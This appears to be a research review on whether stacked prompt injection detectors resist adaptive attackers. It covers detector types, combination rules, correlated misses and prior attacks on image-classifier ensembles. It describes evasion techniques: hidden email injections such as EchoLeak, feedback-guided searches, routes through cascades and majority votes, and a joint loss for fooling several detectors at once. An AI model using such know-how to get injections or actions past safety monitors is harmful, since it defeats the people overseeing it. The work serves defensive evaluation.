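# Do Stacked Prompt Injection Detectors Resist Adaptive Attackers?

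## What are prompt injection detectors, and how are they combined?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of text-generating model behind chatbots. The attacker places text in content the system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the system do the attacker's task instead of the user's. A prompt injection detector examines the model's input, output, or internal state and either flags an attack or lets the input pass. Deployers often run several detectors, or detectors alongside other safeguards, on the same system, which is called a stack or ensemble.

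For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise her two latest messages, one of which was written by an attacker. The attacker's message asks the reader to send a confirmation to an outside address, and the assistant may comply because it has a tool for sending email. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) turned this scenario into a public contest, in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get an email past the assistant's defences and trigger the unauthorised message. One successful email read like a chatty reminder from a colleague in trouble with the boss.

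*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt injection to how applications build their input. The application joins a trusted instruction p and outside data d into one string, and the model computes its response F(p‖d) from the whole string. Nothing in that step prevents d from containing its own instructions.

Products have had the same flaw. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed Microsoft that a single email could make its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant gather and leak internal data without the victim clicking anything. Copilot already had an injection classifier, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the email got past it because the wording looked like a normal business request to the human recipient. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers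 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get the model to produce what its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection involves a third-party attacker, and the user is usually the victim.

Even so, much of the evidence on how well detectors resist attack comes from jailbreak defences. In both prompt injection and jailbreaking, a classifier checks the model's input or output, and an attacker rewrites text until the classifier no longer flags it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) treat both as instances of an older problem, inputs altered to fool a machine-learning model, and attack both kinds of defence with the same methods.

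The analogy with jailbreaks is weakest in what a detector can look for. A jailbreak usually aims at content that is objectionable wherever it appears, so a filter can search for that content. An injection can request something harmless in itself, such as sending a confirmation email, which is an attack only because the wrong person asked for it. Real office mail is full of requests, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that text classifiers cannot separate legitimate ones from attacks with the same surface features. General safety training does not seem to solve this problem either. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a small classifier trained on a broad list of harms, on a set of known injections, and it caught 42% of them.

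### Types of detector

The simplest detectors use pattern rules, which are keywords and regular expressions (search patterns for text) that match phrases common in attacks, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. Shire and Kim built one that flags an input if any pattern matches. Other rule sets add up evidence into an overall risk score. The one in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) has 26 pattern detectors and also flags any input that scores at least 0.5. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they catch only phrasings that someone has written down. In their main test, Shire and Kim's detector caught 3.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms.

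Most off-the-shelf detectors are small fine-tuned classifiers. Nasr and colleagues describe how Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and the academic model PIGuard are all built by training a compact language model of the BERT family, which processes text but doesn't generate it, on a mixture of harmless prompts and known jailbreaks or injections. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1. Many of these models can process only about 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so a long document has to be split into pieces, and the detector can miss an instruction surrounded by other text. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, planted instructions in legal contracts to measure this. The first version of Protect AI's detector flagged three of four bluntly worded instructions when they were presented alone, but flagged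 them only 2% of the time when they were inside a contract.

A language model can also act as a judge. The deployer prompts a general-purpose model to decide whether the input contains an injection. PromptArmor, for example, asks OpenAI's GPT-4o for a yes or a no. The judge can use context that a small classifier ignores. Heimann and colleagues prompted theirs to consider whom an instruction addresses and what effect it would have, and with that prompt Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 separated altered from unaltered contracts perfectly. Judges are slow, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, put one call to a judge at about 1.5 seconds, roughly ten thousand times as long as a scan with pattern rules.

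Probes detect injections from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. TaskTracker compares activations from before and after the model processes the outside data, and uses a linear classifier to decide whether the model's task has drifted. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the activations at the last token of the input, taken from the layer that best separated clean from contaminated examples. It feeds them to a logistic regression trained on 20,000 samples. Probes need access to a model's internals, so if the assistant runs on a closed model, the deployer can pass the text through a smaller open one instead.

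Two other detectors test how a model behaves when given the suspicious text. In *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the deployer instructs a detection model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text being checked. If the key is missing from the output, the text has presumably taken over the model, and the system flags it. Liu, Jia and colleagues fine-tune the detection model as a minimax game, alternating between finding injections that evade it and training it to catch them. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the assistant's tools returned in the first run. If the assistant repeats a tool call from the first run, the user's request cannot be the cause, so MELON infers that the content contains an injection. Nasr and colleagues class both as secret-knowledge defences because each relies on something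 the attacker supposedly does not know.

Zou and colleagues tested most of these detectors on the same data. The table gives each detector's false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flagged) and miss rate (the share of attacks it let pass), both averaged over several datasets.

| Detector | What it reads | What it returns | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | the text | a score | 10.1% | 75.9% |
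| Prompt Guard | the text | a score | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | the text | a score | 0.7% | 70.2% |
| PromptArmor | the text, through a prompted model | yes or no | 1.3% | 45.9% |
| TaskTracker | change in activations | a score | 27.4% | 31.7% |
| DataSentinel | a model's reply to a secret task | key repeated or not | 33.6% | 10.4% |
| PIShield | activations at the last token | a score | 0.5% | 1.4% |

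PIShield's developers designed the test, and their clean material was mostly questions, passages and stories, which contain fewer requests than office mail does. The averages also combine very different results. DataSentinel, for example, flagged almost none of the harmless short texts but every harmless document in the two long-text sets. Error rates can also differ widely between tests. A Protect AI classifier missed 14% of attacks in Shire and Kim's own collection, but 76% here.

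### Thresholds

The system blocks an input x when its score s(x) reaches a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Protect AI classifier in Shire and Kim's test missed 14.2% of attacks and flagged 21.6% of harmless prompts that discussed security topics. At 0.002, it missed 8.7% and flagged 32.2%.

Sometimes adjusting the threshold doesn't help. A classifier that Shire and Kim trained gave scores of 0.9 or higher to about a third of the harmless security-related prompts. A threshold high enough to let these prompts through would no longer catch attacks.

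The tolerable false positive rate depends on the traffic. Abdelnabi and colleagues set their classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails in calibration data. Heimann and colleagues tested detectors on contracts, which consist largely of directives. At its default threshold, the second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 61% of documents in one clean collection and 43% in another, rates too high for a law firm to tolerate. The first version flagged only 0.6% and 2.4%, but it missed nearly all the injections the researchers planted.

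### Combination rules

Suppose n detectors each return 1 to flag an input and 0 to pass it. Under the veto rule, one flag blocks the input. Under majority vote, more than half of the detectors must flag it, and a quorum rule generalises this to any required number k. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) applies a quorum rule to detectors attached to different layers of one model. Assuming the layers' errors are roughly independent, it derives a false positive rate that falls exponentially with the number of layers used.

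*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the veto and majority rules on attacks against web agents, AI systems that browse and act on websites for a user. One test set contained 31 malicious emails and messages. Of five text detectors, PromptArmor caught 17 and DataSentinel caught 12, while the other three caught none. The veto rule caught 22, because DataSentinel caught five that PromptArmor had missed. Majority vote caught none, because it needed flags from three detectors and only two flagged anything. On harmless comments and issue reports, the veto rule's false positive rate was 2.5%, almost exactly the sum of the individual detectors' rates, because the detectors tended to flag different comments.

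A weighted vote gives more weight to detectors that have performed better in the past. A learned combination trains a model on the detectors' scores. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, feeds five scores from three detectors into an ensemble of decision trees. The ensemble can learn, for instance, to use one score only when another is low.

In a cascade, cheap detectors run first and pass some inputs on to an expensive one, which can correct errors only on the inputs it receives. Heimann and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 screen every contract and sent only the ones it flagged to Opus 4.8. Haiku alone flagged 80% of contracts that contained a harmless note to an AI reviewer. Adding Opus reduced this to zero, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus on every contract. But this design can only remove false positives. Attacks that Haiku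 misses never reach Opus, so an attacker only needs to evade Haiku.

Zhang and colleagues instead have GPT-4o decide when the fast detectors' vote is close. On their benchmark of 450 inputs, a majority vote among the fast detectors missed 25.1% of attacks, GPT-4o alone missed 11.8%, and a cascade that trusted all the fast detectors equally missed 7.8%. Their own system, SCOUT, which predicts which fast detectors to trust for each input, missed 6.3%. This design also leaves an opening for attackers, because an input that the fast detectors confidently agree is harmless never reaches GPT-4o.

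### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attack is fixed in advance, usually taken from a published set, and does not respond to the defence. Shire and Kim's attacker is static because it draws inputs from a fixed collection and gets no feedback. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues say that running a standard attack algorithm against a new defence does not quite qualify as adaptive, and they complain that researchers often do this without adjusting the algorithm to the defence's design. They also assume the attacker has a large computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break.

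How well an attacker can adapt depends on access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With the weights (white-box access), the attacker can inspect the model's internal states and calculate which changes to the text would lower a detector's score.
- With scores alone, the attacker can try variations and keep whichever brings the score down, much as one finds the top of a hill in fog.
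- With only the final output, such as a yes or a no, the attacker learns whether an attempt worked and nothing about how close it came.

With a stack, an attacker may also learn which component blocked an attempt, and can then work on the detectors one at a time. Without that information, a blocked attacker can't tell whether the last change got past one detector but triggered another, or had no effect.

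Evaluations also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the defence. Participants in the LLMail-Inject contest knew how each defence worked and learned after every attempt which objectives they had met, such as whether the email had escaped detection and whether the assistant had called the tool. They did not know the system prompt or the exact names of the tool and its arguments. This is a fair model of a determined outsider who can read a vendor's documentation but not its code. Zou and colleagues assume a stronger attacker for PIShield, one with white-box access to both the assistant's model and the detector.

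### The case for stacking

Advocates of stacks point out that detectors built in different ways fail on different inputs. In a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o was the most accurate single detector, yet it missed 21% of the attacks in the tool-related category, where a small fine-tuned classifier missed none. On the attacks that the benchmark labels hidden or tricky, the classifier missed 36% and GPT-4o missed 14%. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark paper for a product that combines several classifiers with a slower second stage, goes further and claims that the whole system "inherits none of any single component's blind spots".

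On this view, a deployer should choose detectors that differ from each other, even if they are individually somewhat less accurate. The image-detection system in *Fusion Under Component Failure* follows that principle, with one detector that uses an image's meaning, one that uses general visual features and one that uses frequency patterns. Two versions of the same detector were the least diverse pair in the system.

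Combining detectors also caught more attacks in the contest data. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed 25,323 emails that had made the assistant call its sending tool. An early text classifier caught 60.4% of them and a TaskTracker probe caught 76.1%. Together, under the veto rule, they caught 89.0%. Adding detectors to a strong judge raised detection by less in absolute terms, from 99.4% to 99.8%.

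Under the veto rule, an attack gets through only if every detector misses it, so adding a detector can shrink the set of inputs that pass but never enlarge it. Other rules don't guarantee this. When Zhang and colleagues added two more detectors to SCOUT's pool, its miss rate rose from 6.3% to 10.2%. Even under the veto rule, a smaller set of passing inputs protects a system only if attackers have trouble finding the ones that remain. The replayed emails were already written, mostly against one defence at a time, and Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who target their router.

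## When do the errors of several detectors multiply?

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. Five such detectors miss one attack in 100,000. People usually expect a lot from a stack because of this multiplication, but it is valid only if one detector missing an attack doesn't change the chance that the others miss it too. Detectors that tend to miss the same attacks add much less protection.

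### The joint miss rate

Suppose two detectors check the same input under the veto rule, so an attack passes only if both miss it. Call their miss rates p1 and p2. The share of attacks that both miss is

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

If the detectors' errors are independent, the probability that both miss an attack is p1·p2. The rest of the formula corrects for overlap. The failure correlation φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between whether detector 1 misses an attack and whether detector 2 misses it. The formula is exact because it is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation.

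If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, their joint miss rate depends on φ, the correlation between their misses. It is 1% when φ is 0, 3.7% when φ is 0.3, 6.4% when φ is 0.6 and 10% when φ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of attacks that get through, compared with uncorrelated misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to analyse stacks of jailbreak defences. They point out that even when φ is positive, a second detector helps if it catches anything the first let through. The correlation makes the gain smaller than multiplying the error rates would predict.

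The correlation between two detectors' misses, φ, cannot reach 1 unless their miss rates are equal. If p1 is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is √(p1(1−p2)/(p2(1−p1))). For a strong detector that misses 1% of attacks and a weak one that misses 50%, the maximum is about 0.1. At that value, the weak detector adds nothing because it misses every attack the strong one misses. A φ of 0.1 can therefore mean that one detector is completely redundant, even though the same value for another pair can mean their misses are nearly independent.

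### Shared difficulty

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program and a voter takes the majority output, in the hope that the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers then ran every version on a million random test cases.

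Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make the same mistakes even when they work separately. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them trouble.

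A little algebra shows why difficulty alone is enough. Let θ(x) be the chance that a detector of some general kind misses attack x. Two detectors of that kind, built separately, both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all attacks, this gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every attack is equally hard to spot. Otherwise the joint miss rate exceeds the product of the individual rates, even though neither detector influences the other. Suppose each detector misses 5% of the easy attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 60% of the hard attacks, which make up the other 10%. Each detector then misses 10.5% of attacks overall. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the true rate is 3.8%, with nearly all of the joint misses coming from the hard attacks. In this example, φ is 0.29.

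Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this reasoning from software reliability to security, including intrusion detection. If components failed independently, a designer could combine two that each fail once in a thousand uses and claim one failure in a million. They call such claims "rarely (if ever) correct". Drawing on models by Eckhardt and Lee and by Hughes, they explain that any common influence on two components, including receiving the same inputs, leads to correlated failures. They add that the multi-version systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

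Stacking helps more when different attacks are hard for each detector to catch. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance of the two detectors' difficulty functions, which can be zero or negative. If it is negative, both detectors miss the same attack less often than they would if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend making each layer of a defence especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

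### Overlap measured on agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far this works with current detectors. The detectors studied are gates on agent actions. Before an AI agent runs a command or calls a tool, the gate reads the proposed action and allows it, warns about it, blocks it or refers it to a human. These gates are meant to stop the damage after an injection has worked, and they do not read the email or web page that contained it.

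Yang collected 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One of the five gates was a set of 174 pattern rules, and the other four were language model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Nobody adapted the actions to get past any of the gates, so the results apply to a fixed set of cases and provide little evidence about the worst an attacker could do.

The clearest comparison pairs one judge, Claude Opus, with either Claude Haiku or the pattern rules. Opus missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. Haiku also missed 59, including 29 that Opus missed. The pattern rules missed 75, but these included only seven that Opus missed.

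| Pair | Individual miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate observed | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 |
| Pattern rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.02 |

To express such results as a number of detectors, Yang defines multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

The number of independent detectors, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate is n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g), where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052, so n is −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. For the rules and the Opus judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint rate is 0.0125, so n is −4.38 / −2.13, or 2.06.

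The other pairs followed the same pattern. Each of the six pairs of judges was equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and each of the four pairs combining rules with a judge to between 1.80 and 2.13. All three Anthropic judges together were equivalent to 1.47 layers. Mixing vendors helped little: pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the original four judges gave between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

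Some of these numbers depend on whether a referral to a human counts as a catch or a miss. The OpenAI judge sent 47 of the dangerous actions for review. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Yang reports everything both ways, and the gap between judge pairs and rule pairs appears in both. The gap also appeared in a repeat of the experiment, which was needed because the provider had used an older version to answer 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5.

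The evidence is too weak to say that rules and judges fail independently. There were only seven joint misses, and the 90% interval for the odds ratio between the rules and Opus runs from 0.37 to 1.79, where 1 means independence. Yang had set a range in advance that would count as evidence of independence, and none of the rule pairs met that standard. On another team's collection, where every gate missed most of the dangerous code, the rule pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

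Detectors also need to be accurate, even when their errors are independent. The rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud accounts and similar systems, which they did not cover. A second detector that misses half of everything, with errors unrelated to the first detector's, still lets through about half of what the first one misses.

Yang's most useful result for choosing detectors may be that how accurate a detector is when tested alone does not predict how much it adds to a stack. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses, but they added nothing to any stack of three judges because the judges had already caught everything the extra rules would have added. Across the four possible stacks of three judges, the basic rules caught 86 actions that had got through, while adding a fourth judge caught 22.

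It is less clear why the judges' misses overlap so much. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many other gates missed it, and found that difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which gates were used for the score. Actions with an encoded or indirect command were less likely than others to get past two judges at once, so disguised commands don't seem to explain the overlap.

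### Ensembles of prompt classifiers

Studies of classifiers that read prompts have mostly measured the accuracy of the whole ensemble. They often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks flagged).

In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Ni and colleagues (2026) built BAGEL, an ensemble of nine copies of Meta's 86-million-parameter classifier, Prompt Guard 2. They fine-tuned each copy on a different public dataset of jailbreaks, injections or plainly harmful requests. For each prompt, a small model uses surface features such as length and punctuation to pick the copy most likely to suit it. BAGEL then picks four others at random, averages the five scores and compares the average with a threshold.

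On held-out parts of the same nine datasets, BAGEL missed 9.5% of attacks and flagged 6.6% of harmless prompts, for an F1 of 0.922. The random companions help, since using only the best-suited copy reduced false alarms but missed far more attacks, even when the researchers assumed that copy was always chosen correctly. Going from five copies to all nine reduced the miss rate only from 9.6% to 8.0%. The joint-miss formula does not apply directly because averaging differs from a veto, but one would expect a small gain from copies that share a base model.

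In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, combined larger and more varied models. They tested five judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 929 prompts. Of these, 770 were harmless messages to public-service chatbots, chosen to include some that resemble attacks. The other 159 were attacks that an automated system had already refined against the chatbots. Each combination used a weighted average of the judges' scores. They fitted the weights and threshold on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest.

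The best single judge reached an F1 of 0.880, the best pair 0.896 and the best triple 0.901. Only four of the ten pairs beat their better member, and only two of the ten triples beat the best pair within them. All five groups of four did worse than the best triple within them. Le and colleagues call the gains modest. With 159 attacks, the 0.005 gain from the best pair to the best triple amounts to one or two prompts.

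A less accurate judge sometimes improved a stack more than a more accurate one did. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the lowest score of the five judges, yet adding it to the pair of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini raised F1 slightly, while adding the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash lowered it. This agrees with Yang's finding that a detector's own accuracy is a poor predictor of how much it helps a stack.

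Both studies scored their ensembles on fixed test sets, and detectors can behave differently when the data changes. Shire and Kim tested the detectors they had trained on new attacks written in the vocabulary of particular professions. DistilBERT, a small language model that had caught almost everything in ordinary text, caught only 43.5% of the attacks involving code. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies caught 91.6% of them. If either detector could block an input, the pair would have missed at most 8.4% of these attacks, compared with 56.5% for DistilBERT alone. A deployer who looked only at the main test, where DistilBERT had the better F1, might well have left out the simpler classifier.

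### False alarms add up

Under the veto rule, any one detector can also block harmless inputs. Suppose five detectors each flag 1% of harmless inputs. The stack flags 1% if they all flag the same inputs, 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) if their false alarms are independent, and 5% if no two detectors ever flag the same harmless input. To keep the total at 1% with independent false alarms, the deployer has to make each detector less sensitive, so that it flags only about 0.2% of harmless inputs. Each detector then misses more attacks.

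A detector catches more attacks when it is allowed to flag more harmless inputs, though how many more depends on the detector. Shire and Kim's DistilBERT missed 3.7% of the attacks in their main test when it was allowed to flag 1% of harmless inputs, and fewer than 1% when it was allowed to flag 5%. A fair comparison is therefore between a stack and a single detector with the same total false positive rate.

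At the same total false positive rate, a stack of similar detectors can miss more attacks than a single detector. For example, one detector might miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless inputs. To add a second without raising the total false positive rate, the deployer halves the rate of each, which might raise each miss rate to 20%. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 4% of attacks. If the pair is worth only 1.3 multiplication-equivalent layers, like many of Yang's judges, it misses 0.2 to the power 1.3, or 12.3%, which is worse than the single detector. The correlated pair would still beat the single detector, missing 7%, if halving the false positive rate raised each miss rate only to 13%.

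Under a veto, a deployer therefore wants detectors that miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless actions. Detectors can overlap in one kind of error without overlapping in the other. In Yang's study, the misses of the pattern rules and the DeepSeek judge were almost uncorrelated, but each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, and six of these were the same. If the false alarms were independent, about one would be expected to match.

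Shire and Kim's results suggest that injection detectors also share a cause of false alarms. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 in the main test, yet it flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security topics taken from public collections. Their other two trained detectors flagged 46%. Even the hand-written pattern rules, which had raised no false alarms in the main test, flagged 23% of a harder set of harmless prompts. Legitimate questions about system prompts or hidden instructions use the same words as attacks, and this seems to cause false alarms in very different detectors. When detectors flag the same harmless prompts, stacking them produces fewer false alarms in total, but most of the wrongly flagged prompts come from people who write about security.

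None of the three trained detectors could keep F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the harmless security prompts, whatever the threshold. The lowest average flagging rate any of them reached was 22.6%. Adding 419 specially written harmless examples to the training data helped only with similar examples. The best detector's false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on those, but stayed at 31% on the prompts from public collections. The same detector flagged 81% of harmless security prompts when Shire and Kim wrapped them in a data format, padded them with other text or put an official-looking line in front.

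Low false-alarm rates matter because attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, only 7% of the best detector's flags in the main test would be correct, or about 13 false alarms for each attack caught. If a stack caught every attack but also flagged 4.9% of harmless inputs, only 2% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged 1% of harmless inputs in total, 9% would be correct.

### What changes when the attacker searches

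So far, a miss rate has meant the share of some collection of attacks that gets through. An attacker who knows about the detectors has no reason to draw at random from that collection. They need only one input that gets past every detector and makes the assistant carry out their task. A joint miss rate of one in 100,000 means that such inputs are rare in the test collection, but an attacker may still be able to find one easily.

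An attacker who can choose between two wordings at each of 20 places in a message has more than a million versions to try. If five independent detectors each miss 10% of those versions, about ten versions get past all five. Some of those ten may no longer work, because wording that gets past the detectors may also fail to make the assistant follow the injected instructions. A stack can therefore help the defender by forcing attackers to use weaker wording.

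If a share q of candidates both work and pass, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each try has a one in 1,000 chance of success (q = 0.001), an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries and a 99% chance in about 4,600. Participants in the LLMail-Inject contest averaged 550 attempts each, which at this q would give a 42% chance of success.

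The formula also shows how much an extra detector slows blind guessing. A new, independent detector that misses 10% of the remaining candidates reduces q tenfold, so the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. In Yang's data, adding Haiku to Opus would only double the number of tries, while adding the pattern rules would multiply it by more than eight. If each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, even a tenfold increase may not deter anyone. The increase matters more if each attempt requires a new account or risks alerting a human.

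In practice, tries are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A thousand small rewordings of one blocked email may all fail for the same reason. Suppose 1% of attack goals can be phrased in a style that passes one time in ten, and the other 99% never pass. The average q is still one in 1,000, but an attacker who sticks to one random goal succeeds only about 1% of the time, even after a thousand tries. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can change the goal or the approach.

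Randomness in the defence can also give an attacker more chances to succeed. BAGEL draws four of its five classifiers at random, so an attacker could resubmit the same borderline prompt and face a different group. Hassan and colleagues did not test for this.

Feedback shortens an attacker's search much more than luck does. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough. A stack that reveals which detector blocked an input gives the attacker a similar advantage, though detectors are harder to solve one at a time than dials, because a change that gets past one may trigger another.

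A measured miss rate can become irrelevant when the attacker knows the defence. Yang notes that an attacker who knows the pattern rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules then miss everything, and a stack that was worth two layers on the test collection is reduced to the judge alone. Yang therefore warns deployers not to treat a value near 2 as protection against an attack aimed at the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured correlations under attack and likewise conclude that no such correlation predicts what an attacker achieves against the assembled stack.

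### When an added detector can let new attacks through

If any detector in a stack can block an input on its own, and the stack keeps its thresholds fixed and leaves the input unchanged, adding another detector cannot let through anything the stack previously blocked. This holds even when the attacker searches for inputs that evade the detectors. Deployers often break one of these conditions.

Adding a detector can let through attacks that were previously blocked, most often because the deployer loosens the existing detector to limit false alarms. Suppose a single detector blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more. The deployer adds a second detector and raises the first one's threshold to 0.7 to keep the total number of false alarms down. An attack that scores 0.6 on the first detector used to be blocked, but now it passes if the second detector misses it. The larger stack may still catch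 more attacks on average, but an attacker can search for the ones it newly lets through.

Averaging has a similar effect even if no one decides to loosen anything, because a new member with a low score can pull an attack's average below the threshold. Hassan and colleagues also recalibrate BAGEL's threshold whenever they add a classifier, and its best value fell from 0.69 with three classifiers to 0.58 with nine. Each update therefore lets through some inputs that were previously blocked and blocks some that previously passed.

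Under a majority vote, adding detectors can make a system miss attacks it used to catch. If one detector catches an attack and the deployer adds two that miss it, the attack gets through by two votes to one, even if the new detectors are accurate on everything else. An attacker needs to evade only two of the three, and can choose the two that are easiest to evade together.

Layers that alter the input are harder to reason about. Some defences delete suspicious text, rephrase the input or put a warning in front of it. A later detector then judges different text from what the attacker wrote, and an edit might remove the feature that would have triggered it. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that the joint-miss identity holds only for detectors that see the same input in parallel, while a deployed stack often runs them in sequence.

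The error can also be large on harmless traffic. The seven safeguards in their jailbreak study included a system prompt that encourages refusal and a layer that scrambles some characters in the prompt. From measurements of each safeguard alone, they estimated that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

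## What did earlier attacks on ensembles of image classifiers show?

Much of what security researchers expect from stacked detectors comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find one by gradient descent, in which they calculate the small change to each pixel that would most increase the classifier's error, make that change and repeat.

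Classifiers that resist such changes proved hard to build, so researchers tried to detect the altered images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten of these detectors and got past all of them. One was a neural network that caught 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the classifier and this detector together, every attack succeeded, and the average distortion (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

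### Three combined defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether weak defences become strong when combined. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the model and its defences. They sampled 100 images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly.

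Two of the combinations had parts designed to work together. Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The other, specialists+1, has one classifier for all ten digits and twenty more for subsets of digits, chosen by which digits attacks tend to confuse. An attack should leave some of these classifiers disagreeing.

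He and colleagues assembled the last combination themselves from three independently developed detectors and applied the veto rule. Of the three combinations, it is the most similar to a stack of prompt injection detectors.

The attack succeeded on every image against feature squeezing and the specialists, and it also evaded the three detectors. The table gives the average distortion it needed.

| Defence | Images | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Full combination |
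|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists+1 | digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

Stacking did force the attacker to distort images more, by about 60% for the three detectors and 81% for the specialists, but He and colleagues judged the changes still small, and on the photographs imperceptible. These figures are also based on the smallest distortions the attack found, which may not be the smallest possible. On photographs, the full feature-squeezing system took less distortion to fool than colour reduction alone, so the search against colour reduction had probably missed smaller distortions that would have worked.

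He et al. suspected that the three detectors shared weaknesses. Images made to fool only one detector also fooled another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

### The attacker's joint objective

An attacker who faces several detectors can write all the requirements into one quantity and let gradient descent reduce it. If detector j gives an input x′ the score s_j(x′) and has the threshold τ_j, the attacker minimises

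size of the change + c · [attack loss(x′) + Σ_j λ_j · max(0, s_j(x′) − τ_j)]

The attack loss measures how far the image is from receiving the wrong label. Each detector adds a penalty that falls to zero when its score drops to the threshold, and the weights c and λ_j set how much each term counts. He and colleagues used the highest of their three detectors' scores instead of a sum, so the search always targeted the detector with the highest score.

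This works well when the scores change smoothly with the pixels, have similar scales, and decrease together. The attacker can then minimise the whole stack as a single function, and each extra detector adds one term to it.

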